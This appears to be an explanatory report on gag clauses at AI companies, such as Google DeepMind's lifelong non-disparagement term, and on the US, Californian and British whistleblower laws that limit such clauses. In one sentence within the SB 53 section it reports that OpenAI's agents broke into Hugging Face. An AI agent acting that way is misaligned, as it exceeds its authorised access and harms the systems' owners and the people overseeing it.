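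Sofia Liguori joined in May 2023 as a research engineer and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She came to object to two of Google's contracts. One was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. The other, announced in April 2026, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google says its Israeli work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

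Liguori first tried to raise the matter inside the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. Liguori says that news articles she shared on internal channels were deleted if they contained the word "genocide", under a rule against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

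Liguori then criticised Google in interviews with the BBC and others, knowing her contract forbade it for life. She told Breese she had always been prepared to be fired but that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion, so it could afford to fight her for as long as it liked. Yet the contracts she was criticising had already been in the newspapers for months or years.

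The clause did not silence her, but her case is weak evidence of how it affects others. She had already decided to leave and felt so strongly that she could no longer do her job. Someone with milder doubts, or who hoped to work with Google again, might have judged the risk too great and stayed silent without anyone knowing.

She thinks employees overestimate the danger. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she distinguishes between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". Her view agrees with the research on non-competes, although she could not have known where the real boundary was when she gave her first interviews, and Google might have sued.

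After Liguori spoke, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. They were a little like the recruiters who got a reminder, except that they learned about the clause from someone who had just broken hers. The reminder alone should make people more cautious, but Liguori's example should make them less so, because Google had not sued her.

Wilkins reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also asked Google to remove the clause from their contracts. The two employees who spoke to the Washington Post did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

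### Google's response

As concessions, Google told staff that it would not use the clause against former employees and changed the contracts it gives to new hires. It did not change the old contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

News reports describe the first concession in different ways, and a cautious employee would care about the differences:

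- An executive told UK staff that Google "will not" enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving (Breese). This is a promise.
- Google "does not" enforce it against former employees (International Business Times). This describes a practice.
- Google doesn't plan to enforce it after people leave (The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). This is an intention, which can change.

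Perhaps the executive used only one of these forms and the others are journalists' paraphrases. But an engineer who wants to publish an essay next year needs the exact words, because a newspaper's summary of a staff announcement is weak evidence in court.

Google's second concession was to remove the section that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), so new hires apparently still promise not to criticise the company while they work there. This is easier to defend than a lifelong ban, because anyone who wants to speak can leave. Oddly, though, new hires, who know very little, will be free to criticise Google when they leave, while colleagues who have been there for years remain bound on paper.

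One anonymous employee said of the old contracts, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Another possible reason is inertia, since lawyers copy clauses from one template to the next and nobody may have thought about this one for years. But that explanation gets weaker the longer the clause stays in place. Once a company says it will never enforce a term against former staff, the term can only affect people who haven't heard the promise or don't trust it. A short letter to each employee would remove that effect too.

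Google may be about to do something similar. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that the company was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively because of Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn gives no date or wording for the amendments, and staff have only the promise until the contracts change. They may soon have more bargaining power, because about 1,200 London employees are due to vote on forming a union.

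### What AI staff think they may say

Google has not disclosed how many people are subject to the lifelong clause, and even less is known about how many it has silenced. Two anonymous interviews and a discussion among dozens of people show that the worry exists, but not how common it is. If sixty people took part in the discussion, they would be 5% of the London office, and they were probably more worried than those who ignored it.

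Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what staff at AI companies think their contracts forbid. The ideal survey would ask them which of several sample statements they could lawfully post, such as a criticism of a published safety report or a description of an unpublished test. Comparing their answers with their actual contracts would show how many people overestimate or underestimate the restrictions. The survey should also ask separately about fear of a lawsuit, dismissal, losing equity and upsetting colleagues. Without those answers, a company could delete a clause that few people had worried about and find that staff still did not speak up.

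### Anthropic's statement of 2024

Anthropic had a smaller dispute of this kind two years earlier. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had started removing the terms from its standard agreements that June. McCandlish said the company had never tied them to vested equity.

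Anthropic assured people who had already signed that they could tell others so, and that it would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. The first assurance avoids the secrecy that OpenAI had imposed. The second covers only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff would have to decide whether that counted as one. Google's promise seems to cover criticism of every kind, but only from people who have left.

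Steinhorn reports that Liguori looked into other leading AI companies and found none with such a restrictive clause. That may be true today, but Anthropic's old contracts outside the United States, though perhaps milder in wording, suggest that DeepMind was not always the only company to ask new hires for this sort of promise.

### A promise, a release or a deletion

A company that regrets a clause can promise not to enforce it, sign a release or delete it from the contract. All three make good headlines, but they leave the employee with rather different things:

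| | What the employee has | Can the company change its mind? | Does it cover past criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to enforce | An announcement or an email | Possibly | Depends on the wording |
| Written release | A signed document that names the old agreement | No, if the release is valid | Yes, if it says so |
| Deletion from an existing contract | An amended contract | Only if the employee agrees | Not necessarily |
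| Deletion from new contracts only | Nothing, for existing staff | Not applicable | No |

A company can promise thousands of people in a day that it won't enforce a clause. A court may hold the company to that promise if someone relied on it before speaking out, but that person would have to prove what the company said and then argue about what it meant. New managers might also take a different view of enforcement. Some of OpenAI's emails to former staff had this weakness because the company wrote only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

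A signed release is stronger because the employee can show it to a lawyer, a publisher or a new employer. The company named in the contract, which may be a subsidiary, has to sign it. Under English law, a company that gives up a right for nothing in return should normally do so by deed, a formal type of signed document. A good release would also cover any clause that keeps the agreement secret.

Deleting the clause is the clearest option for someone who has not spoken yet, since it leaves no clause to interpret. For someone like Liguori, who spoke while the clause was in force, a release of past breaches would be more useful. Doing both would be safest. Even after deletion, the same promise may remain in other documents, such as an equity agreement or a settlement.

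Evidence on which remedy works best is thin. Cowgill and colleagues randomly released some of their recruiters from the non-compete several months early, and this group was 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's job than those still bound by it. Prescott and Starr's information experiment suggests that telling people a clause is unenforceable only partly removes its deterrent effect. Together these results favour releasing people over informing them, but neither study compared the two directly, and both were about changing jobs.

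A public, precise promise not to enforce the clause should still weaken its deterrent effect considerably. In the engineer's example, the whole $60,000 expected cost came from the 20% chance of being sued. If a promise cut that chance to 1%, the expected cost would fall to $3,000 without any change in the contract. People who already distrust the company are the least likely to be reassured, and they may have the most to say.

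These remedies do little to help current employees who want to speak out, because they can still lose their jobs and unvested equity.

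## Securities, labour and harassment laws that limit these clauses

Staff at Google DeepMind who want to criticise Google after they leave depend on its promise not to enforce their contracts. Employees do not need such a promise for some kinds of speech, because the law overrides the contract. In the United States, each of these laws protects speech to a particular audience or about a particular subject, such as reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or accounts of sexual harassment. British law goes further and protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken the law. But neither country gives employees a general right to criticise their employer.

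### The SEC's whistleblower rule

In 2010 Congress set up a programme that pays people for reporting securities violations. If their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Companies could defeat the programme by forbidding staff to talk to the SEC, so the agency adopted Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011.

*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR) bans "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication. It exempts agreements about certain information that comes from legally representing a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff, the staff may also talk to that employee without asking the company's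 lawyers.

The rule protects any individual, including former employees, contractors and customers. It covers reports of possible violations, so a person who turns out to be wrong is still protected. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, notes that the ban could seemingly apply to anyone, because it begins with "No person". But the rule covers only communication with the SEC, so a company can forbid its staff to talk to newspapers without breaking it.

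The SEC brought its first case over the wording of an agreement in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering firm in Houston. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that the company could discipline or fire them for discussing the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. According to the SEC (2015), these investigations included allegations of possible securities violations. Asking for approval would have revealed a witness's report to the company before the witness made it. KBR paid $130,000 and added wording clarifying that staff could go to federal agencies without permission.

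Some later penalties were much larger:

| Company and year | Who signed | The problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | They needed approval before talking to outsiders | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Some departing employees | They gave up whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | New and departing employees | No exception for reports to the SEC; leavers had to state that they had filed no complaints | $10 million |
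| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Clients who received a credit or settlement | They could answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first | $18 million |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | 148 departing employees | They gave up whistleblower awards | $148,000 |

The case against the investment firm D. E. Shaw most closely resembles that of OpenAI, whose departure agreements led whistleblowers to complain to the SEC under the same rule. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 people leaving D. E. Shaw had to affirm that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, according to the SEC (2023). Someone who had already gone to the SEC had to either lie or lose the money, and refusing to sign would have revealed the complaint to the firm. D. E. Shaw emailed all staff in 2017 to say they were free to talk to regulators, but it left the releases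 unchanged until 2023, and the SEC evidently did not think the email was enough.

Monolith matters because it was privately held, as OpenAI still is. According to the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, Monolith had only 236 employees, and its separation agreements contained seemingly standard whistleblower wording. The agreements let departing employees take part in government investigations but made them give up any award for doing so. The SEC (2023) warned that the rule binds both private and public companies. A private company can also break securities law, for example by misleading the investors who buy its shares.

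### Why an unused clause can break the rule

A company can break Rule 21F-17 without threatening anyone, because the "any action" it prohibits can include asking someone to sign a contract. SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found a violation because people had to give up possible whistleblower awards to get their severance pay. The agency acknowledged that it knew of no case in which the retailer had enforced the clause, or of anyone who had stayed silent because of it.

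The SEC does not have to prove that a clause kept a particular person quiet, and there is a good reason for this. When a clause works, the employee says nothing and the company has nothing to enforce, so there is no visible sign of its effect. If the SEC had to prove that someone kept quiet, it would mostly catch clauses that had failed. But because it doesn't have to, these cases are poor evidence of deterrence. In KBR's case, the SEC relied on a "potential chilling effect" and did not need to show an actual one.

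A company could object that a clause nobody reads doesn't impede anybody. Many of the recruiters in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues never noticed the non-compete on page seven, although a later reminder changed their behaviour. No judge ruled on this objection in the five cases above, because all five companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

The cases show that a carve-out doesn't rescue an agreement if another term undermines it. Two Sigma, another investment firm, settled with the SEC in January 2025. Its separation agreements contained a carve-out but also made people state as fact that they had filed no complaint, according to National Law Review's *SEC Charges Two Sigma*. The SEC objected that this could identify whistleblowers and cost them the payments due after they left. J.P. Morgan's wording was incomplete in another way, because it let clients reply to the agency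 but not approach it, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). This would have been little use to a client who knew about a problem the SEC had not yet discovered.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC used the rule often until early 2025. In September 2024 it charged seven public companies in one sweep, which the law firm Jenner & Block covered in *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. After the Two Sigma settlement, the SEC brought no similar case for 16 months. The Foot Locker settlement of 22 May 2026 was the first under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Four days earlier, the SEC had dropped its own decades-old ban on companies that settled publicly denying its findings.

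Debevoise, a law firm, expects the current SEC to be less active but still to pursue clear violations. It also notes that Foot Locker's penalty comes to exactly $1,000 for each agreement and may become a benchmark. D. E. Shaw had paid roughly $25,000 for each release, although its penalty also covered the contracts of new hires. A price of $1,000 would hardly worry a large technology company. For the 500 or so people who may have signed OpenAI's departure agreements, it would come to $500,000, less than a third of the equity that Kokotajlo alone was prepared to lose. (The SEC has not announced any finding that OpenAI broke the rule.)

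Foot Locker's $148,000 penalty was only about 0.04% of the $343 million in civil penalties that the SEC (2026) reported for the year to September. But having to rewrite contracts and explain an SEC order to investors may influence companies more than the fine does. Debevoise advises companies to check equity agreements and tender documents as well as employment contracts.

The company pays the penalty to the government, not to the people who signed. The SEC orders the company to stop breaking the rule, but what happens to old contracts depends partly on the company. Monolith told former employees in writing that they could still claim awards, and the SEC took this into account when it set the penalty.

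### Severance agreements and McLaren Macomb

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, applied it to severance agreements. The case involved McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had permanently furloughed 11 employees during the pandemic and offered them severance pay if they kept the terms secret and did not disparage the hospital.

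The Board ruled that such an agreement is unlawful if it has "a reasonable tendency to interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees in using their rights under the Act. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* explains that offering one is also unlawful, even if the employee never signs it. The Board reasoned that the offer makes a payment depend on giving up a legal right. Someone who accepts it might refuse to help former colleagues with a complaint, or the Board with an investigation. As with the SEC's rule, nobody has to show that an employee kept quiet.

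Two Board decisions from 2020 had allowed employers merely to offer these terms, according to HR Dive. An administrative law judge applied those decisions and cleared the hospital, partly because its agreements did not affect employees' "previously accrued benefits", according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*. OpenAI's agreements did put already earned benefits at risk, so they might have been unlawful even under the older test, at least for staff whom the Act covers.

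The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others for the employer. It probably covers an engineer who reviews colleagues' code, but probably not a team leader who can discipline colleagues. As a director of global public policy, Wynn-Williams would almost certainly have been excluded. The exclusion also applies to many of the people who see a company's most important decisions.

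Protection also depends on the subject of the speech. Thompson Coburn (2026) lists pay, benefits, harassment, discrimination and safety at work among the protected topics. Employees may sometimes take these complaints to the press, but complaints about a product are much riskier. In 1953 the US Supreme Court held that a television station could fire technicians for disloyalty. During a dispute with the station, they had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. An engineer who warns that a product could hurt customers might well lose for the same reason, unless the danger also affects staff.

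In September 2024, a federal appeal court upheld the NLRB's order against the hospital in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (Sixth Circuit, 2024). According to the opinion, the NLRB had also accused the hospital of bypassing the employees' union. The court took no position on whether the NLRB had been right to overturn its 2020 decisions. It also marked the opinion as not for publication, which limits its value as a precedent.

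The Board's ruling survived the change of government in 2025, but its future looks doubtful. In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew a memo with instructions for regional offices to enforce the ruling even against agreements people had already signed, according to Perkins Coie (2026). The ruling stayed in force, and on 7 April 2026 the Board unanimously applied it to Prime Communications, a phone retailer whose non-disparagement terms were meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026).

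Two of the three members who decided that case said they were open to reconsidering the ruling, according to the NLRB (2026). Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) notes that they did not overturn it because the Board traditionally needs a three-member majority to do so. The Board has had such a majority since August, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member (UE's *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions*).

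Later that month Crystal Carey, the general counsel, issued a memo asking the new majority to revisit several earlier decisions (Benesch, 2026). She wants the Board to overrule one of them, McLaren Macomb, in a case about a medical practice called Valley Radiology. The Board has already overturned a different 2023 decision, on employee discipline, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). The Board had apparently not yet ruled on severance agreements by early December.

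Even while the ruling stands, the Board cannot fine an employer, but it can order one to stop using the terms and to tell staff about their rights. Employees normally have six months to file a charge, so someone who learns years later that a clause was unlawful may be too late to file one over the original offer.

### Trade secrets reported in confidence

A warning about a product may contain a trade secret, such as the design of a model or the results of an unpublished test. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal, and it protects contractors and consultants as well as employees.

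The immunity is narrower than protection for "blowing the whistle on unlawful employer behavior", as Arnow-Richman and colleagues loosely describe it. It doesn't cover an employee who gives the secret to a journalist or an outside safety researcher. It protects only against claims under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality clause. A court could refuse to enforce the clause on grounds of public policy, but the employee would have to risk the lawsuit to find out. The Act also does not excuse breaking into a colleague's files to get the evidence.

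Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information, or refer to a company policy that explains it. A contract without this notice is still valid, but the employer can't claim legal costs or exemplary damages from that employee under the Act, which matters little to a company that never expects to sue. Exemplary damages can be up to twice the ordinary damages for a wilful and malicious breach, so for a company that lost $1 million, omitting the notice could reduce its largest possible claim from $3 million to $1 million.

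### The Speak Out Act

The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in sexual harassment or sexual assault disputes if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. It protects speech to any audience, including the press, as long as the alleged conduct would have broken the law. A new hire who signs a broad clause and is later harassed can therefore describe the harassment in public.

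The Act does not cover most settlements, because people sign those after a dispute has begun. Employers also face no fine under it for keeping unenforceable clauses in their contracts, and those clauses may still deter people who don't know the law. For Wynn-Williams, the result may depend on when the "dispute" began, which may also matter under the arbitration law she is relying on.

### California's Silenced No More Act and similar laws

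California's Silenced No More Act took effect in January 2022 and covers much more than sexual harassment. It strengthened the state's 2019 law, one of the three that Sockin and colleagues studied for their effect on Glassdoor reviews. Employers can't use a non-disparagement clause, or any similar term in a separation agreement, to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employees can disclose these acts to anyone and need only reasonable cause to believe the conduct is unlawful.

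Any non-disparagement clause that employers may still use must make clear that nothing in the agreement prevents the employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". This wording does not specify whom the employee may talk to, so an employee may not realise that it covers disclosures to journalists.

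Someone offered a separation agreement must also have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. This is a short period, and the seven-day deadline that OpenAI gave some departing employees would usually have met the requirement. A clause that violates the Act is unenforceable, but employers can still keep the amount of a payment secret and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts at work.

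Other states have chosen different subjects and remedies:

- **Washington** protects people who disclose conduct that they reasonably believe was illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, a wage violation or sexual assault, or that violates a clear mandate of public policy. Its 2022 law also covers settlements. An employer that breaks it owes the employee at least $10,000 plus legal costs.
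- **New York** allows confidentiality in settlements of discrimination and harassment claims only if the person complaining wants it. Since late 2023 such a settlement can't make that person pay a fixed sum, or give back the settlement money, for speaking out.

New York's ban on fixed sums is unusual because it removes part of the financial threat as well as the promise of silence. Meta is claiming such a sum from Wynn-Williams, $50,000 for each alleged breach. But the New York law covers only settlements of certain claims, so it would not stop a company from putting a fixed sum in an ordinary contract that restricts criticism of its products.

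Arnow-Richman and colleagues call the state laws an "inconsistent and incomplete regulatory patchwork". They warn that a company with staff in many states can write the most lenient state's law into every contract. California limits this by letting employees who live and work there reject such a term if the employer made it a condition of employment, unless their own lawyer negotiated it.

Employers may also ignore the law. Arnow-Richman and colleagues recount that in 2021 a California agency accused the games company Activision Blizzard of pressing employees to sign away their right to speak to the agency's investigators. The agency also alleged that employees had to notify the company before disclosing anything to the agency, much as KBR had required of its witnesses.

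### The law in Britain

British whistleblowing law dates from 1998 and covers workers, a wider group than employees. It voids any term in a contract or settlement to the extent that the term stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is not illegal.

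The worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. "The company tested this product for four days and it caught fire twice" would probably qualify, but "the managers are reckless" would not. Google DeepMind's lifelong clause could not lawfully prevent the first kind of statement if the worker met the other conditions, but it might still prohibit the second.

The conditions get stricter as the audience gets wider:

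1. A worker can go to the employer with a reasonable belief.
2. To go to a regulator on an official list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that regulator's responsibilities.
3. To go to a newspaper, the worker must normally also have a further reason, such as having already told the employer or regulator. The worker must not act for personal gain, and going to the newspaper must be reasonable in the circumstances.

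For exceptionally serious matters, a worker can skip the earlier steps if that is reasonable. A worker who suffers retaliation for a protected disclosure can claim uncapped compensation from an employment tribunal.

Once the NDA provisions of the Employment Rights Act 2025 take effect, they will void any term in an employment contract or settlement that stops a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. Ministers can make exceptions, which could allow some people to choose a confidential settlement. The Act does not give workers new freedom to criticise a product.

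An NDA signed since October 2025 cannot stop a victim of crime in England or Wales from talking to certain people, including the police, lawyers and close family. This protection does not cover talking to the press.

On 25 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to tighten the law on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) after scandals about powerful men silencing their victims (Mahmood (2026), *Andy Burnham pledges crackdown on use of NDAs to ‘silence’ victims*). Changes from January are meant to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely, and a wider crackdown is planned (Carter (2026), *Andy Burnham moves Nda changes for victims from January*). According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that victims will be free to speak to anyone they choose, even if they have signed an NDA. It is unclear whether this includes NDAs signed before the change.

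The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can discipline lawyers in England and Wales, also restated its position on the improper use of NDAs (So (2026), in *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). This could affect even clauses that never reach a court, because a solicitor who drafts one may be disciplined for it. But the promised changes would not help an engineer who has not been harassed and wants to warn about a dangerous product.

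### A warning to a regulator and then to a newspaper

Suppose an engineer writes to a regulator: "Our product meets every legal requirement, but in our own tests it injured two people in a hundred." A month later the engineer tells a newspaper the same thing. The test results are secret, the engineer supervises nobody, and the contract bans both disclosure and disparagement. Leaving aside California's newer protection for some reports of catastrophic AI risk, the laws would probably apply like this:

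| Law | Letter to the regulator | Interview with the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Protected only if the regulator is the SEC and the facts suggest a securities violation | Not protected |
| National Labor Relations Act | Probably not protected, unless the danger affects staff | Probably not protected, unless the danger affects staff |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Not protected, because the engineer does not suspect a violation of law | Not protected |
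| Speak Out Act | Not protected | Not protected |
| California's Silenced No More Act | Not protected, because the engineer thinks the product is lawful | Not protected, for the same reason |
| British whistleblowing law | Probably protected, if the regulator is on the official list and responsible for this danger | Possibly protected, since the engineer went to the regulator first |

In the United States, the engineer has a much better chance if the company has told investors that the product is safe. The letter could then be a report of possible securities fraud, and neither clause could lawfully stop the engineer from sending it to the SEC. If the engineer suspected fraud and sent the test results in confidence solely to report it, the trade secret immunity would apply too. A listed company such as Anthropic makes many more public statements to investors than a private one, so a safety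 problem is more likely to contradict something it has told them.

American law therefore gives more protection to an engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks a product is illegal than to one who knows it is lawful. This encourages people to describe safety concerns as legal violations, and may discourage careful engineers who won't allege a violation from speaking out.

By going to the newspaper first, the engineer would lose the best argument in Britain for having gone to the press, and could lose an award in the United States. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*, a man who tipped off a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme got nothing because he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. Going to the SEC first could have earned him money, but would not have released him from any promise not to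 talk to the press.

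## Whistleblower laws for AI companies and what they say about contracts and equity

Older American laws give little protection to an employee who warns a regulator about a dangerous but lawful product. California closed part of that gap for AI companies in January 2026, and a bill in Congress would close more of it. The California law and the bill both protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, and limit contracts that would block those reports. They don't protect someone who goes to a newspaper or an outside safety group, or specify whether a company may cancel a whistleblower's equity in response.

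### Lawful dangers and private audiences

Bullock and Arnold use Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999, to show how slowly the law can catch up with technology. By the time courts ruled against Napster, others had launched similar services with slightly different designs, and courts at first found some of these legal. The Supreme Court did not reverse those decisions until 2005. An AI company employee who had to prove that a new danger was illegal might face a similar wait.

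Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger and railway workers who report hazardous conditions, even if they can't show that a law was broken. New York does the same for staff in any industry who report a serious danger to public health or safety. Elsewhere, AI staff mostly need to point to a broken law.

Employees who speak out also need to choose the right audience. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers". Nolan thinks the researchers probably would not qualify as whistleblowers in law, given Charlie Bullock's view that California does not protect disclosures to private groups. But AI companies have begun to give such groups access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation,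 six days of access. Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. A company's own rules therefore mostly determine whether talking to an evaluator is part of the job or grounds for dismissal.

### What staff can report under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from LawAI, the legal think tank where Bullock works, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples in late January 2026. The list has very probably grown since, because newer models tend to use more computing power.

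Any employee of these companies can report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 itself. The Act requires the companies, for example, to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it prohibits them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. These are staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI expects most people whose work relates to AI safety to qualify. But a court could read the definition to include everyone in information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. The definition probably leaves out an engineer on another team who happens to see an alarming test result. It also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies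 often use to test models.

The danger itself must be very large. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
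- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model whose bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time would not meet this test, however obvious the danger. The model that Bullock and Arnold imagined, which users could prompt into carrying out devastating cyberattacks, would not meet it either. They put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, far below the threshold, and a human would be directing the attacks. However, the company in their example also misdescribed its test results. Any employee could report that as a suspected violation if the false statement concerned catastrophic risk, or if a large developer had misstated its compliance with its published safety framework. An employee may therefore have more protection when reporting a misleading statement on the company's website than when reporting the danger it conceals.

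Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened. The San Francisco Public Press seems to misread the law when it reports that most warnings are protected only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees the Act covers, not what they may report.

Covered employees can report concerns to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI notes that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress. It also doubts that a report would achieve much when no law has been broken, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

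### SB 53's ban on silencing contracts

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, California already prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to certain bodies. SB 53 also covers contracts, so an AI developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" one that prevents a covered employee from making a report the Act protects.

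Because the ban covers entering into a contract, a company can break the law by getting an employee to sign, even if it never enforces the clause. The SEC's whistleblower rule works similarly. The ban on enforcement should also help people with older contracts, since a company could not use a clause from 2023 to block a protected report in 2026.

But the ban does not give anyone a right to speak in public. A company could still bar its safety staff for life from criticising it in the press without breaking SB 53, as long as the contract left them free to make protected reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the law when it says SB 53 prohibits agreements that bar staff from speaking publicly.

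Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending a written one every year and making sure each person acknowledges it. The yearly notice looks like the better choice. Cowgill and colleagues found that reminding people about a non-compete clause changed their behavior even when they had hardly looked at the clause. A reminder about a right to speak might work too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

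### Remedies and the first year

An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

This matters because the motive for a dismissal is often disputed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A concern about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold, so someone in her position would probably need to have reported a suspected violation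 of law to be protected.

A judge can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, which could help a lot in a dispute that takes years.

It is less clear how much money an employee can recover. LawAI says a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages. The lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government object that SB 53 does not explicitly authorise compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that these ambiguities will lead to more litigation. The Act preserves remedies under other California laws, which should help someone who reported a violation but may be harder to use for someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

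The state's own penalties for retaliation are small. According to LawAI, the fine is up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks the Act's transparency rules.

No lawsuits or penalties under the whistleblower sections are known from the Act's first eleven months. This is weak evidence about how many people have used those sections, because whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of these reports in 2027. According to Nolan, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October 2026 in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, but nothing public links the inquiry to a report under SB 53.

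### Why California narrowed the protections

Early drafts of SB 53 protected every employee as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed that coverage, according to the San Francisco Public Press. When its reporter asked Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, to explain the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details.

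Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, gave two reasons. He said protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly, and that companies wanted to keep their trade secrets and not be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". Critics were disappointed, including Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft. She said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

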